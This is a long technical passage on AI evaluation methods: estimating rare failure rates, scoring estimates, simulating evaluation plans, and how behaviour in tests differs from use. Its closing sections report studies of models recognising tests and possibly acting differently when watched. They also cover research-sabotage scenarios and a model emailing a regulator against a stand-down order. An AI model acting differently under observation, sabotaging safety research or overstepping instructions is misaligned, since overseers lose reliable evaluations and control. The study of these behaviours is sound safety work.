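Direct sampling needs about 3/p runs to meet this standard, because the chance of seeing no event in that many runs is about 5%. The last row shows that using the altered model can be less efficient than direct sampling when the event is not very rare. Events that allow any order are also harder to estimate, because the sampler has to cover six orderings instead of one. Real failures probably take many more than six forms, and an evaluator may not know what they are.

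### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate a rare failure rate by measuring the failure where it is common and extrapolating back. Their method, amplify-locate-estimate, uses a family of models indexed by α. Failures are rare at low α, where the models of interest are, and become common as α rises.

The evaluator first runs models along the family without marking their outputs, measuring only how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's. The results indicate where failures should be frequent but not yet close to certain. The evaluator then draws one batch at that point, α\*, marks each output as a pass or a fail, and calculates the failure rate P\* and the slope s of its logarithm. The estimate for a model at β is

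P(β) = P\* × exp((β − α\*) s)

Fitting a slope would normally take failure rates from at least two models. Here a single batch is enough, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Differentiating its logarithm gives

s = average, over failures, of the rate at which ln p(y) changes with α

The evaluator can calculate this rate for each sampled failure from its token probabilities.

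In one illustration, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.8, the estimated rate at α = 0 would be 0.12 × exp(−8.1), or about 37 in a million. A slope 10% too steep would make the estimate too low by a factor of 2.2. The method therefore depends on the logarithm of the failure rate following a nearly straight line down to α = 0, including over the range where the evaluator has no measurements.

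Reichherzer and colleagues also measured 41 of the rates directly, and 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't rely on the straight line but requires the sampled failures to cover those of the model of interest. The table compares the two estimates on four of the 12 harder targets, giving each as a multiple of the directly measured rate. Coverage is the share of the directly observed failures whose program also appeared in the batch.

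| Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Extrapolation did better when coverage was poor, and importance sampling did better when it was nearly complete. An evaluator who needs these methods cannot calculate coverage, because that requires the direct sample they are trying to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but both can be much too low even when the gap is small, as in the second row. The results also all come from one model family and short pieces of code.

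### Splitting and weighted ensembles

Another approach keeps the original model and changes which partial outputs it continues. Splitting needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. The evaluator sets a series of levels, L₁ to L_K, with failure at the last one. The failure probability is then

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

At each level, the evaluator drops the cases below it, copies those above it, and lets the copies develop separately. If the probability of reaching each of six levels from the one before is 10%, the overall probability is one in a million. With 1,000 independent cases at each level, the relative error is about 23%, and direct sampling would need over 18 million runs to be as accurate. In practice, copies of the same case resemble each other, so the error is larger.

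The score must also help predict a failure before it appears in the output. If an output looks ordinary until its last sentence and then fails, the evaluator will usually have dropped it long before that sentence.

A weighted ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from simulations of molecules, keeps some of the ordinary cases. It works as follows:

1. Start a fixed number of outputs with equal weights that add up to 1.
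2. Let the original model extend each one to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial outputs into groups with similar prospects of failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

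Suppose that 98 of 100 partial outputs look ordinary and two look closer to failure, and that an evaluator resamples them to get 50 copies from each group and completes every copy. Each ordinary copy has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each copy from the group closer to failure has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five copies from the second group fail and no ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. At that failure rate, 100 runs without this resampling would most likely have shown no failures.

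The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups. If an output has weight w in a group with total weight W and k places, it gets kw/W copies on average, each with weight W/k, so its expected total weight is still w. But poorly chosen groups make the estimate noisy. If one ordinary copy in the example had failed, the estimate would have risen by almost two percentage points, ten times its original value.

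Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, using a classifier to score how toxic each story was. For one prompt, about a million direct runs gave a failure rate of 12.4 per million. Each estimate in the table uses 14,336 samples, and the spread is the standard deviation between repeated estimates. The saving is the number of runs direct sampling would need divided by the number this method needs, so a value below 1 means direct sampling would have been better.

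| How the evaluator grouped partial outputs | Average estimate per million | Spread per million | Saving in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal state, then toxicity score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 times |
| At random | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 times |

Even with the best grouping, the spread was larger than the estimate. The average of 12.9 is very close to the reference value, which itself has a relative error of about 28% because it comes from only about 13 failures. The toxicity score did badly on its own, probably because a story's first few words seldom show how it will continue.

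Another experiment tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For disinformation, where the failure rate was 2.6%, the estimates had a spread of 0.52 percentage points over five repeats. A direct sample of the same size would have had a spread of 0.50 points, so the weighted ensemble was no more precise than direct sampling. Its advantage should be larger for rarer failures, but this experiment didn't include any very rare ones.

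A more distinctive advantage of the weighted ensembles that use the model's internal state is that they can stay accurate when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million, and reused the old samples. These ensembles' estimates were still within about 2% of the reference value. Two methods that had tuned their samplers to the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because those samplers rarely produced the newly included outputs.

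### Extrapolating to riskier inputs

The methods so far mostly estimate the risk of one input at a time. An evaluator who has estimated p(x) for many inputs can also estimate how risky the worst input in a much larger set would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper models how risk varies between prompts, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the more extreme prompts that a larger deployment would bring.

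The statistical tool is extreme-value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the amount z by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The evaluator fits two constants, the scale σ and the shape ξ, to the largest observed values. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−z/σ). Applying the formula to the logarithm of the risk is convenient because risks vary by many powers of ten.

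Suppose that among 10,000 tested inputs, about 100 have a failure risk above one in a million, ten above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. Inputs then become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of a million inputs would fail about 1% of the time. Among inputs with a risk above one in a million, about two thirds of the failures would then come from inputs with a risk above one in 10,000, and the evaluator's sample contains only one such input.

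The pattern cannot continue forever, because no probability exceeds 1, and it may stop much sooner. If risks levelled off at one in 1,000, the first 10,000 inputs would look much the same as if the pattern continued, but the forecast for a million inputs would be ten times too high. A forecast that is too low is more worrying. Suppose one input in 100,000 belongs to a separate group that always fails. A sample of 10,000 would miss the group 90% of the time, and no curve fitted to the other inputs would reveal it.

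The highest observed risks are the most likely to be overestimates, for the same reason as the highest estimates of item discrimination. If all 10,000 inputs had a true risk of one in 10,000 and the evaluator ran each 1,000 times, one or two would fail at least three times, so their estimated risk would be at least 30 times too high. The evaluator can correct this by re-estimating the highest risks from new runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) suggests using rare-event methods to estimate the individual risks for such a forecast.

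### Scoring the estimates

Researchers choose between methods by testing them on events with known probabilities and scoring the errors. Squared error doesn't work here because it barely penalizes large relative errors on very rare events. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while a 1% error on an event with a probability of one in 100,000 has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴.

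Scoring estimates by the squared difference between logarithms solves the problem of scale, but it gives an uncertain evaluator an incentive to report too low a probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The probability that the next run fails is the average of the two, about 50 in a million. But the evaluator would minimise the expected squared log error by reporting one in a million, which is 50 times lower. Under a proper scoring rule, the evaluator does best by reporting the average.

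Wu and Hilton used a proper rule, the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, it is

μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1

The error measure depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often is for rare events. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. An evaluator estimating an unknown failure rate could not make this adjustment.

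Parulekar and Liu propose a family of proper losses that stay finite:

loss = ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = m

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. A higher α (unrelated to the α in amplify-locate-estimate) increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When combining events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by μ^(α−2), so that the same relative error counts about equally at every probability. The table shows these weighted losses for errors of a factor of ten, with ε close to zero.

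| Loss | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The choice of α can change which method performs better. Parulekar and Liu used the models and events from Wu and Hilton to compare the n² recombination method with a new splitting method that works on the model's internal values. With α = 1.5, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination did better, because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities and this loss penalises overestimates lightly. The splitting method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the internal values well even in its tails, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to errors in that fit.

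Evaluating a method also requires enough repetitions to catch its occasional large errors. The squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate 100 times too high is 9,801. One such estimate in 1,000 repetitions would dominate the average, and a test with 100 repetitions would probably miss it. Yang and colleagues therefore report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of estimates stay within, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error. With 128 runs per estimate, their altered models had an average error of 1.17 on this measure, or a factor of about 15 in either direction, for 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million.

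## Simulating an evaluation before running it

An evaluator can test a whole evaluation plan on simulated systems with known abilities before paying for any real runs. This takes very little compute. For example, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated tests under 150 sets of conditions in about three minutes.

### The procedure

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise medical statisticians to plan a simulation under five headings: its aims, the way it generates data, the quantity to estimate, the methods to compare and the measures of performance. For an AI evaluation, the procedure is:

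1. Choose true values for the system's ability and for the difficulty and discrimination of every item.
2. For each run, calculate the pass probability P and draw a random number between 0 and 1. Record a pass if the number is below P.
3. Apply the planned item selection, stopping rule and analysis to these artificial responses.
4. Record the estimate, its 95% interval, whether the interval contains the true ability, and what the runs would have cost.
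5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more with new random numbers.
6. Do the same for other true abilities and other plans.

The analysis in step 3 may use only what the evaluator will know in practice. If the evaluator plans to calibrate the items on 30 earlier models, they have to simulate 30 models, calibrate the items on the simulated responses, and use the estimated difficulties instead of the true ones. Morris and colleagues say a common pitfall is confusing what the simulator knows with what the analyst can know.

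The repetitions show the bias directly, because the true value is known. They also give four other results:

- The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. It should match the standard error that the analysis reports.
- The average interval width shows how precise the evaluation will claim to be.
- Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval it should be 95%.
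- The cost matters most for adaptive tests, because some systems need many more items than others.

Coverage can be too low because the estimates are biased or because the intervals are too narrow. To tell these apart, Morris and colleagues suggest counting how often the interval contains the average estimate instead of the true value. If that happens 95% of the time, the problem is bias.

Simulation results also have sampling error. With R repetitions and coverage C, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(C(1 − C)/R). At 95% coverage, this is 2.2 percentage points for 100 repetitions and 0.5 points for 1,900. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles that included simulations, and 93 did not mention this uncertainty. They recommend testing competing plans on the same artificial data, so that chance differences in the data don't favor one plan, and including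 a method with known properties to check the code.

### Sixty items, arranged two ways

Suppose an evaluator can run 60 items, each with discrimination 1. One plan uses only items of difficulty 0. The other uses 20 items at each of the difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The table shows the standard error of the estimated ability under each plan.

| True ability | All 60 at difficulty 0 | 20 each at −2, 0 and 2 |
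|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The first plan is better if the system's ability is within about 1.7 units of zero, and the second is better beyond that.

These figures are approximations from Fisher information, which needs no simulation but leaves out some of what a full simulation would show. When every item has the same difficulty and discrimination, the results of a long simulation are easy to calculate. A system of ability 3 would pass all 60 items of the first plan in about 5% of tests, and maximum likelihood would then give no estimate. In the other 95%, the estimates would average 3.08 with a spread of 0.58, and the intervals would contain the true value 98% of the time. With the second plan, the system would pass every item in only about one in 1,600 tests.

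The formula's 0.61 therefore matches the spread of the existing estimates fairly well. Morris and colleagues advise counting the missing estimates first. Leaving them out would be misleading here, because they come from the tests on which the system did best. The evaluator could add a prior, report only a lower bound for a perfect record, or include harder items. The simulated analysis should include whichever option the evaluator chooses.

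Simulation can also show when adding data makes an estimate worse. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combined two kinds of response: the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, and a pass or fail. When the simulation started with 100 models with probability responses and added models with pass/fail responses, the errors in the item parameters increased at first. The analysis weighted all responses equally, although pass/fail responses are noisier.

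### Replaying recorded responses

An evaluator who has the results of past models can use them in place of artificial responses. The evaluator hides one model's results and reveals the result for each item only when the planned procedure selects it, as if the test were live. The evaluator then compares the final estimate with the model's score on the whole benchmark. The calibration data have to exclude the hidden model and should preferably exclude its close relatives too.

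A replay can reveal problems the evaluator never thought of, because the recorded responses already contain the effects of defective items, near-duplicate questions, oddly shaped response curves and skills that vary separately. A fully artificial simulation includes these problems only if the evaluator adds them.

On the other hand, a replay can't compare an estimate with the model's true ability, which is unknown. The full benchmark score is only an estimate of performance on similar questions, so a short test could reproduce the score perfectly and still be a few points off the true value. A replay also can't test items or conditions that nobody has recorded, or show what would happen if a developer updated a hosted model halfway through the test. If the record holds only one run per item, each item gives the same result every time, so the replay leaves out the randomness between runs.

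Some evaluators simulate new data by repeatedly drawing random samples from a recorded data set. Morris and colleagues warn that this treats the data set as if it were the whole population. If two equally good models scored 71% and 70% by luck, the evaluators would be simulating new data as if the models really differed by one point.

The choice of which past models to hide can reverse a simulation's conclusion. Bowyer and colleagues replayed results from public benchmarks, using 30 earlier models and 10% of the questions. The table compares their main method, which selects relevant questions that do not duplicate one another, with the plain average of a random sample. It reports root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

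| Hidden models | Earlier models | Selected questions | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to resemble the earlier ones | Full range | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| One whole family | Other families | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Strongest 30% | Weakest 70% | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Strongest 30% | Weaker half | 11.4 | 3.8 |

An evaluator who ran only the first replay would choose the selection method and expect about half the error of random sampling. If the next model were much stronger than the earlier ones, the error would be three times that of random sampling. Hiding a whole model family hardly changed the results, so a replay that tests only for unfamiliar families would not reveal this larger error.

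The replay should therefore match how the evaluator will use the plan. For most evaluators, this means keeping models in order of release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted 84 models by date and predicted scores for the newest third from either the oldest or the middle third. Prediction was easier from the middle third. If an evaluator expects to use a calibration for a year, the replay should leave a gap of about a year between the models used for calibration and the models being predicted.

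### When the same model generates and analyses the data

An artificial simulation makes a plan look too good if it uses the same response model to generate and analyse the data. The analysis then assumes exactly the right response curve, which it will not do with real systems.

Kang's study simulated results for ten systems on ten items using the two-parameter curve, then removed up to 70% of the results, mostly in a way that left some systems with only easy items and others with only hard ones. The rank correlation between simple averages and true ability fell as low as 0.24. Ability estimates based on the same two-parameter curve kept a rank correlation of at least 0.993 with true ability in all 150 conditions.

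It is informative that the averages failed, because comparing systems on items of different difficulty would produce errors under almost any response model. The near-perfect result for IRT is much weaker evidence because, as Kang acknowledges, the set-up intentionally favours methods that model item difficulty. Kang does not claim that real evaluations follow the two-parameter curve.

In a parameter-recovery study, researchers generate data from known parameters and check how well an analysis recovers them. The comparison of calibration methods by Jiang and colleagues was one. This check is necessary because a method that fails on data from its own model is unlikely to do better on real data, but passing it proves less than it seems to.

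The main simulation in *Joint Estimation* had 100 models and 100 items, with 100 repetitions. In further simulations with 25 to 1,000 models or items, the reported standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates. The simulation assumed that pass-or-fail responses and probabilities had the same average for a given ability. *Joint Estimation* then analysed real results for 22 models on two public leaderboards, one with pass-or-fail responses and one with probabilities. The pass-or-fail responses tended to give higher ability estimates. More repetitions of the simulation could not have revealed this difference, because the simulated data were generated without it.

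*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a statistical model with 15 or 30 skills and reported strong recovery in every setting. However, its smallest simulation had 500 test-takers, and few evaluators have results from that many AI models. A recovery study is useful to an evaluator only if its sample sizes are close to the evaluator's own.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, checked their estimates using both simulated and real data. They had 17 language models grade students' answers to science questions, and estimated how difficult each answer was to grade. When they simulated results from the fitted model and estimated the difficulties again, the new estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the values used in the simulation. They also split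 the 17 language models into two halves and estimated the difficulties separately from each half's real results. The correlation between those two sets of estimates was 0.79.

This drop alone does not show that the model was wrong. Each half had only eight or nine graders, and the second figure compares two noisy estimates with each other instead of one estimate with the truth. By a standard formula for the effect of test length, a correlation of 0.90 with the truth would imply only about 0.67 between halves. The actual agreement was higher, perhaps because graders in both halves made the same mistakes, which would raise agreement without making the estimates more accurate.

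### Departures to build in

To avoid the trap, the evaluator should generate data that break the assumptions of the analysis. The table gives approximate figures from doing this for the plan with 60 items at difficulty 0, when the system's true ability is 0 and the analysis assumes the two-parameter curve and independent results.

| Departure | Average estimate | Coverage, 60 items | Coverage, 600 items |
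|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong curve: guessing gives a pass rate of at least 25% | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Second ability: half the items test a skill on which the system is one unit weaker | −0.5 | 56% | 0% |
| Correlated runs: a fifth as many tasks, each run five times | 0.0 | about 70% | about 70% |
| Faulty grading: the grader fails 10% of correct answers | −0.2 | 88% | 33% |

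The row for correlated runs uses the earlier example, in which five runs of a task provide only about as much information as 1.5 separate tasks. The estimates are unbiased, but the intervals are too narrow unless the evaluator analyses the runs of each task as a group.

The other three departures cause bias. Morris and colleagues explain that a larger sample then makes coverage worse, because the intervals narrow around the wrong value. They recommend simulating several sample sizes whenever bias is possible. If grading is faulty, a simulation with 60 items might give 88% coverage, which looks acceptable, but one with 600 items would show that the evaluation needs a better grader.

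These departures are still simpler than real ones. A grader that fails a random 10% of correct answers is easy to simulate, but Cong and colleagues found that grading errors are not random. Answers that differed more in meaning from the reference answer tended to be harder to grade, and graders tended to label the hardest answers partly correct. A strong system that solves problems in unusual ways might therefore lose more marks than a weaker one that gives standard answers. The simulation can include this by making the error rate depend on the system or the item.

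A fifth departure is a system stronger than any in the calibration data. The evaluator can simulate earlier models with abilities between −1 and 1, calibrate the items on them, and test a system of ability 3. The simulation should redo the calibration in every repetition so that the results include calibration error.

*Tidy simulation* (2025) lists the factors varied in a simulation as one of the most important things to report. Departures can also make each other worse, so Morris and colleagues prefer to vary factors in combination when computing time allows. For example, faulty grading and a second ability both lower the estimate in the table, so an evaluator who simulated each one alone would underestimate the possible bias.

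### Language models as simulated test-takers

An evaluator can also ask a language model to play test-takers of different abilities, rather than drawing passes and fails from a formula. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) prompted a model to act at assigned skill levels and compared assessment methods by how closely they recovered those levels. Unlike a formula, this produces realistic answers for a grader to mark. But the assigned level is a true value only if the model performs at that level.

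Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tested how well language models imitate students. They had results from 536 students on 15 fraction problems, and asked eight model configurations to produce the same number of simulated students. In the baseline condition, they prompted the models only for a typical student's answers.

For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the difficulties estimated from these answers had almost no correlation with those from real students (−0.06 with the model's reasoning mode on and 0.00 with it off). The simulated students were too good, which made the items look too easy by an average of six units with reasoning on and four with it off. They were also too similar, with standard deviations in ability of 0.22 and 0.03 respectively, compared with 1 for real students. When nearly all test-takers give the same answers,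 their results contain almost no information about which items are harder.

The results improved when each prompt listed which of five skills the student had mastered. With the skills assigned at random, the correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.49. Giving the simulated students the same mix of skills as the real ones often improved the results further, but this requires data from real students. Some of the other models still did poorly. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a typical error of over three units on a scale where most students are within two units of the average. Zhou and colleagues studied only one short test, so the figures may not apply to other subjects.

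*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Ormerod trained models to answer like students at specified ability levels, then used the models' answers to rebuild each item's response curve. The method matched or beat the baselines and seemed especially good at estimating discrimination. Unlike prompting, this method requires training a model for the population it is meant to imitate.

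Both studies simulate students. Simulating AI systems raises a further difficulty, because a prompt can make a model perform below its ability but not above it. Even when Zhou and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 27B to simulate students who had mastered every skill, the simulated students reached only about the average human level. Simulated test-takers are therefore least useful for planning the evaluation of a model stronger than any that exists. For ordinary calibration, running a few cheap real models is probably safer than asking one model to imitate many.

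### What to fix before the first real run

The evaluator should first state which result would change a decision. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any system with an ability of 2 or more, and will skip them only if the whole 95% interval for the system's ability is below 2. All items have difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. The table shows approximately how often the developer would skip the safeguards. The last column again assumes a grader that marks 10% of correct answers wrong.

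| Items | True ability 1.5 | True ability 2 | True ability 2, faulty grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48% | 3% | 12% |
| 120 | 79% | 3% | 20% |
| 180 | 91% | 2% | 25% |

The developer can use the second column to choose the sample size. With 60 items, a system half a unit below the threshold would get unnecessary safeguards about half the time. If that is too often, the developer can pay for 120 or 180 items. The last column shows that the grader has to be fixed first, because a larger test with the faulty grader would be more likely to leave a system at the threshold without safeguards. If the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result, the evaluation can't affect this decision, and the money is better spent elsewhere.

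The stopping rule also needs to be simulated. Suppose the evaluator plans 60 items but calculates the interval after every 12, and stops as soon as it lies below 2. Each look is another chance for the interval to fall below 2 by luck, so even with a perfect grader the developer would skip the safeguards for a system at the threshold about 7.5% of the time instead of 3%. The evaluator can still stop early, but has to use wider intervals at each look and check by simulation that the overall error rate is acceptable.

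The plan should also specify the analysis, including the response curve, any prior, and the treatment of perfect records and failed runs. For agents, it should also say how to score runs in which the system cheats. An evaluator who chooses among several analyses after seeing the results can't rely on the simulated coverage, because the simulation tested only one analysis and not the process of choosing. If the choice must depend on the data, for instance because the first method may fail to give an estimate, the evaluator can write the choice down as a rule and simulate the whole procedure.

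## How behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

A plan that works in simulation can still give a wrong answer about a system in use, because every run takes place in a test. If the system behaves differently there, the estimate has a bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, has two parts:

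mean squared error = variance + bias²

For a pass rate near one half, the variance of the estimate from n independent runs is about 0.25/n. Suppose the test setting makes the pass rate five percentage points higher than it would be in use. The squared bias is then 0.0025, and with 100 runs the variance is also 0.0025. Beyond 100 runs, most of the error comes from the bias. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

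| Runs | No bias | Bias of 2.5 points | Bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With 100 runs and a five-point bias, halving the bias reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of runs. Going from 400 runs to 10,000 reduces it by only another 0.6 points. An evaluator with money left after a few hundred runs would do better to spend it on making the test more like real use.

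### Sources of the difference

The mix of requests in tests often differs from the mix in real use. Reweighting the results can correct for this, but not for anything that changes how the system responds to a given request, such as simpler tools, different instructions or the system recognising that it is being tested.

Simplified environments tend to make agents look more capable than they will be in use. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 437 tasks, many from real requests on sites such as GitHub and Reddit, and keeps complications that benchmarks usually remove. An agent may have to find a suitable online tool, clean a messy data set before analysing it, or identify an anime series from a description with mistakes. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the 15 models, at 46%.

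The researchers then took subsets of the tasks and removed one complication at a time. Each success rate in the table is an average over three runs of each task.

| Complication | GPT-5, without | GPT-5, with | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key information hidden in files | 61.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Agent has to find the right tool | 53.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
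| Vague or mistaken request | 48.1% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

The complications lowered success rates by 3 to 15 points. The drop varies with the model and the complication, so an evaluator can't subtract a standard correction from a benchmark score. In the first two rows, the two versions seem to contain different numbers of tasks. For example, 49.6% is 186 successes in 375 runs, but no whole number of successes in 375 runs gives the 61.67% that the paper reports for the simpler version. Part of the drop may therefore come from the choice of tasks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may show smaller drops.

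Changing the evaluator model's instructions can move results in either direction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An evaluator model played the user and made up the tools' outputs, while the model under test worked as a research assistant. The researchers had told the evaluator model to look for misaligned behaviour, and it sometimes made a harmless task more worrying. For example, it might turn a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to make the model solve students' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused that request. When the researchers changed the instructions to remove this pressure, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

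### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that models' awareness of being tested can undermine conclusions about how they behave outside tests. "Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model can tell tests from real use, that it mentions it might be in a test, or that it behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested.

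Evaluators measure a model's ability to recognise a test by asking it to classify transcripts, and they measure how often it mentions a test by searching its answers and reasoning. A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it while working, or it may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the rate of mentions as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to classify transcripts as probably closer to an upper bound.

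Neither measure gives the bias. Suppose that suspecting a test changes the rate of some behaviour by d, and that everything else about the test matches real use. Then

bias = (share of test runs with suspicion − share of real runs with suspicion) × d

If a model suspects it is being tested in 30% of test runs and 5% of runs in real use, and suspicion lowers its rate of misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, the test underestimates misbehaviour in real use by five percentage points. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, this bias is zero, even if the model recognises every test.

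One way to estimate d is to change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping the test the same. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then found a direction in its internal activity whose removal suppressed that behaviour. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure d in models without such training.

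### Separating the task from the environment

A model may suspect a test because of what someone asks it to do, or because the tools and replies look fake. Souly and colleagues used three sets of transcripts to separate these effects:

- real coding sessions, in which the institute's staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code
- ordinary tasks summarised from those sessions and run again in a simulated environment
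- scenarios in the same simulated environment that gave the model a chance to sabotage research on AI safety.

The researchers showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When both involved ordinary coding tasks, the most accurate model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time, and most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario, all the models in this comparison tended to identify it correctly, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. The models therefore seem to have recognised simulated transcripts much more from the task than from the simulated environment.

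Souly and colleagues do not state in the text how many pairs they used. With 50 pairs, a model that guessed would score 62% or more about 6% of the time, but with 200 it would almost never do so. A score far below 50% would also suggest that a model can tell the transcripts apart but labels them the wrong way round. The design has no real sessions with a chance to sabotage safety research, so it shows the task's effect only in the simulated environment.

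Some models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Across the test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often raised the possibility and then acted as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning.

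These rates also depend on which versions of a conversation the researchers count. The evaluator model could go back and try another approach when the tested model mentioned a test or refused, so the final version tends to contain fewer mentions than the earlier ones.

Human reviewers checked a subset of the transcripts that an automatic grader had flagged for sabotage and judged every one they checked to be a false alarm. With no confirmed sabotage, the study can't show whether suspicion of being tested made sabotage less common. A model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody is testing it would have produced the same result.

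### Making simulated tests more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make such tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, the open-source testing tool that the UK researchers had also built on, and started with 149 scenarios. In their first method, critique refinement, the evaluator model drafts four versions of every message and tool output. A copy of the tested model criticises each version and the evaluator model revises it, for two rounds. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

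The tested model compared each simulated transcript with real ones, drawn from 20 chats and 20 coding sessions. The main measure was the realism win rate, the share of these comparisons in which the model judged the simulated transcript more realistic. If it could not tell simulated transcripts from real ones, the rate would be about 50%. An automatic judge also scored how concerning the model's behaviour was.

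| Model tested | Win rate, original test | Win rate, refined test | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The refined tests are clearly more realistic by this measure, though all four models still recognised most of them. The method may exaggerate the improvement, because copies of the same model both choose the messages and judge the finished transcripts.

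The changes in behaviour are hard to attribute to lower awareness, because the refined tests were also longer, more gradual and less blatant. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this after finding evidence of wrongdoing, when someone bluntly ordered it to stand down and it could not reach anyone else. The refined tests did not create that situation. Sonnet 4.6, however, more often went along with harmful requests made during routine work.

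The refined tests measured something slightly different than intended. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. The win rates still improved when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only the scenarios that stayed close to their purpose.

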